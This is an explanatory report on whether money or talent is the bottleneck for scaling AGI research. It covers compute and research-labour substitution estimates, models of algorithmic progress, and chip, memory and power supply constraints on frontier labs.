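# Scaling AGI research when funding is unlimited: whether money or talent is the bottleneck

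## What the question asks and what money has to buy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and the biggest spend tens of billions of dollars a year. It is unclear whether more money would bring AGI much closer. Lack of money might be limiting progress, or the limit might be things that money buys slowly or not at all, such as able researchers, new chip factories and ideas nobody has had yet.

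People disagree about where the line for AGI lies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, defines general intelligence in *AI in 2030* as an AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and proposes testing models with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind, arguing that human thinking is not general. The dispute matters less for judging the effect of money than for predicting a date, because the same few inputs move a model towards any of these lines.

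A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. By its median estimates, the five labs each used computing power equal to between about 615,000 and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025.

Twenty years ago, people who aimed at AGI had no such funding. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, explained that the small Novamente project was looking for donors because it lived on the little revenue from its consulting work, and progress that way was "massively" too slow. A group like that needs money for salaries, because its members know what they want to program but cannot afford to work on it full time. OpenCog, the open-source project that followed, had the same trouble.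 By contrast, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic sold shares worth $81 billion in November and, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), listed computing, infrastructure, and hiring and keeping staff among the uses for the money. Five million dollars would pay a few dozen programmers for a year, but it would last less than an hour at the rate of OpenAI's commitment to computing power for 2026, which is about $50 billion. It is therefore harder to tell whether more money would help OpenAI than it was for Novamente.

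### How a lab makes a model

A modern AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. A training run feeds it data and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers until the outputs improve. Before that run, researchers have to decide what the network should look like, what data to feed it, in what order, and with what settings. They test ideas about these choices on small models, then try the ones that work at a larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labour into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, watching over the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking what to try next). It describes most progress as incremental, with staff scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

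All this experimentation uses far more computing than the run that produces the finished model. The best measured case comes from outside the frontier labs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, took 8.34 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour). The final runs used 1.49 million of them. The other 82% went to development, meaning experiments, failed runs, and comparisons in which the team changed one ingredient to see its effect. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining, where a model learns from an enormous body of text. It took more than 91% in every later stage, where the team taught the model to follow instructions or reason at length, because each stage had its own settings and data to tune.

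Commercial labs publish less, but their accounts also show that a lab's largest research expense is finding out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found 22.6% and 12.3%. These shares of spending differ from shares of calculations done, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

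The field's word for computing power, and for the amount of calculation done with it, is compute. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A lab's compute has three uses:

- Training compute goes into the model that the lab will release or use.
- Experiment compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas.
- Inference compute runs a finished model, either for customers or for the lab's own work.

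Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. Until recently, inference for the lab's own work used little compute. In the first half of 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which means the share started at 1% or less. The company adds that such figures show adoption and do not by themselves measure research progress.

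### From money to capability

Money can improve a model only by buying people, data, or chips and the electricity to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two steps from these purchases to a better model as a chain of inputs and outputs.

In the first step, researchers, experiment compute and, increasingly, AI models running on inference compute produce better methods. Economists of AI call the resulting gain in capability from the same compute algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, A has tripled. Their example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match it on the standard measure of text prediction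 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

In the second step, the methods meet a large training run. Capability depends on data and on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T:

effective compute = A × T

A lab that triples A and quadruples T trains its next model with twelve times the effective compute. Because the two multiply in this simple formula, more of one can make up for less of the other, so a company can try to buy progress by hiring scientists or by buying chips. The formula may be too simple. Some evidence suggests that certain better methods help mainly in large training runs, in which case A and T are not independent.

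On the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, capability has risen by about the same amount each time effective compute grew by the same factor. Going from 1 unit to 10 brings about as much improvement as going from 10 to 100. A budget must therefore keep multiplying to buy steady progress, because adding a fixed sum each year buys less and less. This is the simplest reason the labs keep wanting more money.

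The chain also has two feedback loops. Better models help with the research, and OpenAI has reported using inference compute this way. Better models also earn revenue or attract investors, which pays for more of everything. OpenAI calls this second loop its flywheel, in which more compute leads to better models, better products, more revenue and then more compute. In practice, more of the money has come from investors who expect future returns than from revenue. If funding is unlimited, the lab has the money now and this loop never has to pay for itself. The remaining questions are whether chips, people and data arrive as fast as the money does, and whether progress keeps up with them.

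### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that would speed progress most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. It can be identified by comparing how much faster the work would go if each input alone rose by 10%. Economists measure this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1%.

Take an invented lab whose researchers can prepare 100 experiments a week and whose chips can run 60.

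| Situation | Researchers can prepare | Chips can run | Experiments done |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% more researchers | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% more compute | 100 | 66 | 66 |
| Compute doubled | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Compute doubled, then 10% more researchers | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| Compute doubled, then 10% more compute | 100 | 132 | 100 |

At the start, compute is the bottleneck, so new researchers would add nothing. Once the lab doubles its compute, researchers become the bottleneck and more chips would add nothing. Doubling the compute raised the number of experiments by only two thirds because the bottleneck moved partway through. Real labs are less rigid. Researchers who are short of chips can design tests that need less compute, so adding either researchers or chips usually helps somewhat, though one helps more.

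Bottlenecks have moved like this inside actual labs. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, most of it written by the company's own models, though it grants that lines of code overstate the gain. People still had to review the code before it was merged, and review became the new bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If writing code took half of a project's time and then became eight times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster.

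If a lab already spends its budget as well as it can, its accounts show how much its research effort depends on each input. The last dollar spent on chips must add as much as the last dollar spent on staff, or the lab would shift money from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity therefore equals its share of the spending. If compute takes 70% of the research budget and staff 30%, then 10% more compute yields about 7% more research effort, and 10% more staff about 3%. By this marginal test, compute is the bottleneck. But 10% more compute also costs more than twice as much as 10% more staff, so both give the same return per dollar, which is what matters to a lab on an ordinary budget. With unlimited funding, the lab can ignore price, and the bottleneck depends on how much of each input is available.

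The accounts can also mislead, since nobody knows whether labs spend their budgets well. A lab could get cleaner evidence by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that is expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Statistical estimates from past data have not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from four leading AI firms for 2014 to 2024 and found that compute and research labour replace each other easily under one set of assumptions and hardly at all under another.

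The answer may differ between labs. Epoch AI describes companies, including DeepSeek in China, that have many brilliant researchers but too few chips, so they have to work on ways to save compute. For such a lab, the marginal test clearly favours chips.

### Which "unlimited funding"?

The phrase covers several different questions, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people answering different ones.

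The effect of unlimited funding depends on who gets it. A single lab with unlimited money can outbid its rivals for chips and staff. Something like this is already happening. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Most of that stock is still used outside the top labs, so one of them could buy much more. If every lab had unlimited money, they would bid against each other for the existing chips and people, and much of the money would go into higher prices. One lab's gain would partly be another's loss, and the field as a whole would move faster only if the total supply grew or went to those who use it better.

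The answer also depends on the time frame. Over the next year, the supply of chips, power stations and experienced researchers is close to fixed at any price. Over a decade, money can build factories and draw students into the field. Money may therefore speed up AGI a lot for a single lab or over a ten-year programme but hardly help the whole industry over the next year, so people who disagree about its effect may both be right.

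The sharpest distinction is between scaling up a method that exists and finding one that doesn't. If today's methods lead to AGI, the main task is to make the training runs bigger and fix what breaks, and money can buy that work. If they don't, money pays for more attempts at a discovery, but ten times the attempts may not bring it ten times sooner. Epoch AI holds that compute is the main driver of progress, but calls it unclear how much more scaling AGI would take and whether it would also need significant new algorithms. Anthropic notes that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, have come years apart. Doubts about buying such ideas are old. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference what would change with $100 billion a year, far more than anyone was offering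 at the time, and most expected no big payoff.

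## How researchers and compute combine to produce progress

Real labs can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better thinking, unlike the invented lab that could prepare 100 experiments a week but run only 60. Researchers who choose their experiments carefully need fewer of them, and a lab with spare chips can run more experiments instead of choosing so carefully. The better this substitution works, the more a lab can speed up research by buying whichever input is easier to get. When it works badly, the scarcer input limits progress however much the lab spends on the other.

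### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones wrote down the usual model of research in 1995, with whole economies in mind. The version for AI is:

increase in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into one quantity, research effort. The Greek letters are constants:

- θ sets the scale, meaning how much progress one unit of effort brings.
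- λ governs what happens when effort rises all at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If it is 0.7, twice the effort brings only 1.6 times the progress, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
- φ governs how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, constant effort raises A by the same percentage every year. If it is lower, the percentage shrinks as A grows, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

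In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicate text from training data scraped off the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

λ and φ determine the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with good records of both its improvements and the tests behind them. For frontier AI, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

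A return of 1 limits what a sudden gift of money can do. In the simplest such case, λ = 1 and φ = 0. Suppose a funder multiplies a lab's research effort by ten overnight and then holds it there. The next tripling of A takes about two months instead of twelve, the second takes six and a half months, and the third takes almost twenty. A lab that had instead kept tripling its effort every year would catch up after a little over three years. A one-off increase in resources therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and resources have to keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

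### Ten times the staff

The function F usually takes this form:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like people and chips in the invented lab.

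Give both inputs equal weight, count each in units of what the lab has today, and set λ to 1. Research effort then grows by these factors:

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the staff | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times the staff | 35 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited staff | no ceiling | no ceiling | 2 |
| 10 times the staff and 10 times the compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula for research effort becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With ten times the staff and the same compute, effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its present level. The 0.5 from compute stays however many people the lab adds, so effort can never more than double. The formula is symmetric, so unlimited chips with the present staff would also only double effort.

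Even a lab with unlimited money adds people and chips at different speeds, and σ determines how much it gains from the faster one while it waits for the slower. If the lab could increase both in equal proportion, σ would make no difference, as the last row shows.

### Estimating σ from what labs bought

The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which arrived at two opposite answers. The method relies on prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to wages. A lab that can easily replace people with compute should have responded by buying much more compute per worker, while a lab that can't should have kept its mix about the same. If labs keep their costs as low as they can, the formula for F implies:

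ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. σ is the slope of a line, and it equals the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They gave each firm its own constant so that lasting differences between firms would not distort the slope. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

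They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs close in size to the lab's largest models. A lab that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, that constant is 1,000. This change adds training compute to the regression as a second explanatory variable, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make people and near-frontier experiments perfect complements.

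The same purchases can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. The relative price has changed by a factor of 10 and the mix by a factor of 100, or 10², so σ is 2. Now suppose the lab's training runs have also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment takes 100 times as many FLOP at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Each researcher still gets the same number of these experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

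The unit also changes what money can buy. If raw compute is the right measure, every extra chip used for experiments speeds up research. But if the right measure is the number of near-frontier experiments, a lab that doubles both the size of its largest training runs and its experiment budget can run no more of these experiments than before. More training compute will make its next model better, but its researchers won't find new methods any faster. To run more near-frontier experiments, the lab would have to increase its experiment budget faster than the size of its largest training runs.

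Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the regression made the estimate collapse, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Both numbers also have odd consequences if taken literally. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights, a lab with no experiment compute would still make progress at about a third of its normal speed. With σ at 0, a lab short of experiments would gain nothing from hiring more or better researchers to design them.

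The data are weak in ways that matter for the choice. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute went to research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every firm, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year and final training runs only 10%, which is nine to one rather than one to three. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio never changed, because the constant in the regression absorbs it. If the true ratio has changed over time, both estimates are less reliable, and the one for near-frontier experiments may mean very little. That version uses the ratio to count experiments, so a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments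 in 2024 as in 2014. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the suspiciously good fit (an R² of 0.98).

The wage figures are also partly guesswork. Total pay comes from company accounts for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated salaries from job advertisements, Glassdoor and similar sites, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and the compute price estimates depend on guesses about which chips each firm was renting.

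The gap between the two versions remains in most of their checks. Using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, they estimated σ at 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for near-frontier experiments. Using only the years since 2020, they got 1.49 and −0.77. But the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they allowed for better algorithms. These let the same chips do more experiments, so compute for research has in effect become cheaper even faster than chip prices have fallen. The lower estimate is close to Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) and leaves little of the original finding that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

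Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with training runs. They suggest that a lab could run a randomised trial more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour each team gets instead of moving people between teams.

Other values of σ in the literature do not fill the gap. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but the figure comes from models of the wider economy. It describes how well different research tasks substitute for each other and, by extension, how well people and the inference compute that runs AI researchers substitute for each other. His model leaves out possible shortages of chips for experiments.

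### The case that compute is the limit

Lacking a good estimate for AI, some researchers at Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the Epoch argument at length and responds to it. If labour and compute are weighted equally, a value near 0.7 means that unlimited research labour could speed up algorithmic progress about sixfold with compute fixed, and that speed would decline as ideas got harder to find.

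Historical trends also offer weak evidence that progress in AI software depends on hardware. Epoch AI notes that the two have improved at similarly rapid rates, and suggests that new hardware may have let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which turned out to be more efficient. If that explains the similar rates, software progress would slow once chips stopped improving or growing in number. However, rising investment could have driven both trends.

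More recent evidence comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tested how the value of a new method depends on scale. They compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for handling text, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. The other improvements they tested added very little.

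Epoch AI concludes that much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may come from running a few old ones at ever larger scale. In the model, some of the growth in A would then be due to growth in training compute. Past researchers would have contributed less than the record suggests, and a lab that hired many more researchers without enlarging its training runs would gain less than it expected. The limit on the size of training runs is separate from a shortage of chips for experiments. A lab might run all the experiments it wants and still see small gains, because its best methods produce large ones only in a training run it can't yet afford or power.

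The extrapolation is bold because the largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the scale at which the 20,000 figure applies. Better training data is a rival explanation for fast progress. Labs now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and build practice environments for particular skills, none of which obviously requires a larger training run. Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 although training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

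Scale also affects which ideas researchers can recognise as good. Alex Paino, who worked on the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that helped small models but failed on large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson treats this dependence on scale as a crux of the dispute. Clever people with few chips can find the important improvements if they show up in small tests, but have to wait for more compute if they show up only near the frontier.

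### Replies from Forethought

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, doubts that factory data apply well to AI labs. The studies behind those elasticities typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but the argument about AI extrapolates from them over several orders of magnitude. Most of the studies also look at the short run. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful, and Cobb–Douglas, with σ = 1, describes long-run growth quite well. AI labs can also run small experiments, stop the failures early and think more about each design, whereas a maker of washing machines cannot learn much from building a tiny one.

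A second reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Those who think compute is the bottleneck can answer that this doesn't allow more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier also moves up. The disagreement therefore depends on the unit of measurement, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

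The past ten years are evidence against the view that near-frontier experiments are indispensable. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Forethought argues that if σ were close to zero, algorithmic progress should have slowed as well, and it did not. The leading labs may have increased their own budgets quickly enough to keep running many experiments at, say, a thousandth of full size. That could explain the continued progress, but only if fairly small experiments are good enough.

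Strong complementarity fits the historical record even less well if the unit is raw compute. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while headcounts at frontier labs have grown two to three times a year even in the recent boom. If σ were 0.5, chips would have stopped being scarce long ago, and labs would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them as they got cheaper. Instead, compute is the labs' largest research expense, and their researchers keep asking for more. An elasticity of 0.7 between people and near-frontier experiments could be consistent with this history, because the number of those experiments has changed far less than the number of chips.

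Forethought also infers σ from which caps on the speed-up seem plausible. Estimates of σ from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up from unlimited research labour at between 2 and 100 times. Forethought finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe, given what a lab could do with a practically endless supply of brilliant researchers. It concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. The figures rest on conversations with AI researchers and on judgement, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

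Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI labs might instead get researchers who are smarter or think faster, and a shortage of compute should hold them back less. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as better data or experiments that need less compute, in which case a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them. The argument about quality applies less to labs staffed by humans than to labs staffed by AI, because a company can hire more people far more easily than it can find a whole workforce as good as its best employee.

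The two camps disagree less than it seems about how much a lab would gain by hiring people. With equal weights on staff and compute, ten times the staff on fixed compute multiplies research effort by about 2.4 if σ is about 0.7, by 2.8 if it is 0.83 and by 3.2 if it is 1. A thousand times the staff multiplies it by about 5, 10 and 32. No company could hire a thousand times its present research staff, so the disagreement matters mostly for AI systems that do research themselves, which a lab could copy in such numbers.

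### A working formula

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered a rule of thumb for converting faster staff into faster progress. The occasion was Anthropic's report of a fourfold gain in productivity from its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the aim was to work out what such a gain would imply if it were real. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes Cobb–Douglas:

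speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster the same staff would have to work, at meetings and thinking as well as coding, to match the help they get from AI. If everyone works four times faster and compute stays the same, algorithmic research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

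The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. They make a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Algorithmic progress, staff 4 times faster | Overall progress, staff 4 times faster | Staff speed-up that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.15 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
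| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |

Under the same formula, with Redwood Research's preferred exponents, quadrupling a lab's experiment compute without changing its staff would make algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast and overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Quadrupling both experiment compute and staff would make overall progress three times as fast, whatever the exponents. For overall progress to be four times as fast, the lab would also have to scale up its training runs four times as fast.

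These results apply at the moment of the speed-up, before ideas get harder to find, and Redwood Research trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. The results also assume that each researcher works faster. Hiring four times as many researchers helps less than making each one four times faster, because of the parallelisation penalty.

Spending figures offer a rough check on the exponents, since an input's share of a well-spent research budget should equal its exponent. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Of this, $4.1 billion went to research compute and $2.7 billion to serving customers, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that had gone to research staff, compute would have made up almost 60% of research spending. Excluding final training runs from research compute would lower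 that share slightly, while excluding sales staff and offices from the $2.9 billion would raise it. These figures therefore suggest a labour exponent of 0.4 or less. At 0.4, staff who worked four times faster would speed up overall progress about 1.7 times.

This check may undervalue people because it assumes that a lab can hire as many researchers as it wants at the going wage. If a lab wants more good researchers but can't find them, the last one it hired contributes more than she is paid, so the share of its budget spent on pay understates how much additional talent would help.

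## Turning money into computing power

A lab that wants more compute must either take over chips that somebody else is using or wait for new ones, although in the formulas for research effort it can raise compute at will. Taking over chips can take just months, but it doesn't add to the world's supply. New chips take between half a year and five years, depending on how many of the necessary factories, buildings and power stations exist when the lab places its order.

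### From an order to a running chip

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these dies. The most expensive part is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC joins the dies and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain.

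When the factories have room, getting from silicon to a running chip takes only about seven months by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before it ships. To count working chips, its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* assumes another three months between sale and use.

The factories are now full, and buyers have to queue. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A buyer who wants more than the existing factories can make has to wait for new ones. The table shows how long each step takes for an order placed in late 2026. The times for data centres, power plants and factory upgrades are estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025).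 Those for new memory and logic factories also draw on what manufacturers told investors in autumn 2026.

| Step | Time needed | What a higher price can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips that are already running | Up to a few months | A lot, at the expense of other users |
| Make and package chips in existing factories | About 4 months, plus the queue | Move the buyer up the queue |
| Install chips in a finished data centre | About 3 months | A little |
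| Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years | A lot: the fastest took 4 months |
| Build a very large site or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Something, mainly by avoiding large sites |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years | Little: the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| Get memory from new factories | 2028 to 2030 | Very little before 2028 |
| Get logic dies from a new factory | About 1.5 to 5 years | Little |

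New chip factories are the slowest step. TSMC announced in October that it would build an extra factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips and start production in the first half of 2028, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. This is fast because TSMC is expanding a site where it already has plans and staff. Epoch AI estimates that building a cutting-edge factory from scratch takes four to five years. TSMC also decides for itself how much to build. It kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion even as it raised its sales forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A customer with unlimited money could offer to pay for more factories, but they would open towards the end of the decade.

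### Paying more for the same memory

AI companies as a group can buy more of an existing factory's output only if the factory has other customers they can outbid. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. AI companies can therefore get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but for HBM and packaging they would mostly be bidding against each other. Packaging capacity has grown quickly, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and memory is now the tighter limit.

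The memory makers can produce more HBM by making less of the ordinary memory called DRAM, but the newest generation, HBM4, needs about three times the factory capacity of conventional DRAM, according to the Korean brokerage KB Securities, whose forecasts Kim (2026) reported in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. Extra money has therefore mostly raised prices. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026), so buyers paid about 4.5 times as much for each unit. AI companies got more of the memory and phone makers got less. Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% this year.

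The memory shortage will not ease soon. Samsung has already sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026) reports that Micron plans to open new factories in 2028 but has warned that they will not ease the shortage immediately. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, is due to start operating, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

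KB Securities' forecasts suggest that much of any new budget could go to higher memory prices. The brokerage expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, and memory's share of such spending to rise from 40% to 57%. If those percentages apply to the same companies' spending, their memory bill would grow by about $415 billion, or 85% of the increase, and everything else by about $70 billion. KB Securities was recommending memory stocks at the time, so its forecast may be too high, but the DRAM figures already show the same pattern.

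### Buildings and electricity

Money works better on construction. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its Colossus data centre for more than 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, a job that normally takes one to two years. *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how Anthropic now pays for speed. It buys chips and cooling equipment itself so that they are ready when the building is. It used to want large sites, then began considering ones with 200 megawatts, and now accepts as little as 50, supplemented by batteries and natural gas, because small supplies of power are easier to find. In upstate New York, the builder of one of its data centres was competing for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. The two companies asked the local union for electricians from other regions and accepted the extra cost.

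Electricity supply is harder to speed up. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI assumes that strong demand will keep the time near the low end. A data centre that draws on the public grid also needs a connection, which depends on regulators and utilities. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, but permits and lawsuits can still delay a connection, and the company lists both among the risks to its business.

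So far, though, large data centres have grown at least as fast as the supply of chips. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The amount of new AI compute sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than in 2023, when Epoch AI puts the growth at about sixfold, even though the big cloud companies have since raised their investment so much that it was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. This is fairly good evidence that the industry as a whole is short of something other than money. Spending less might still have slowed growth, since factories have to keep getting bigger just to maintain a rate of 2.5-fold a year.

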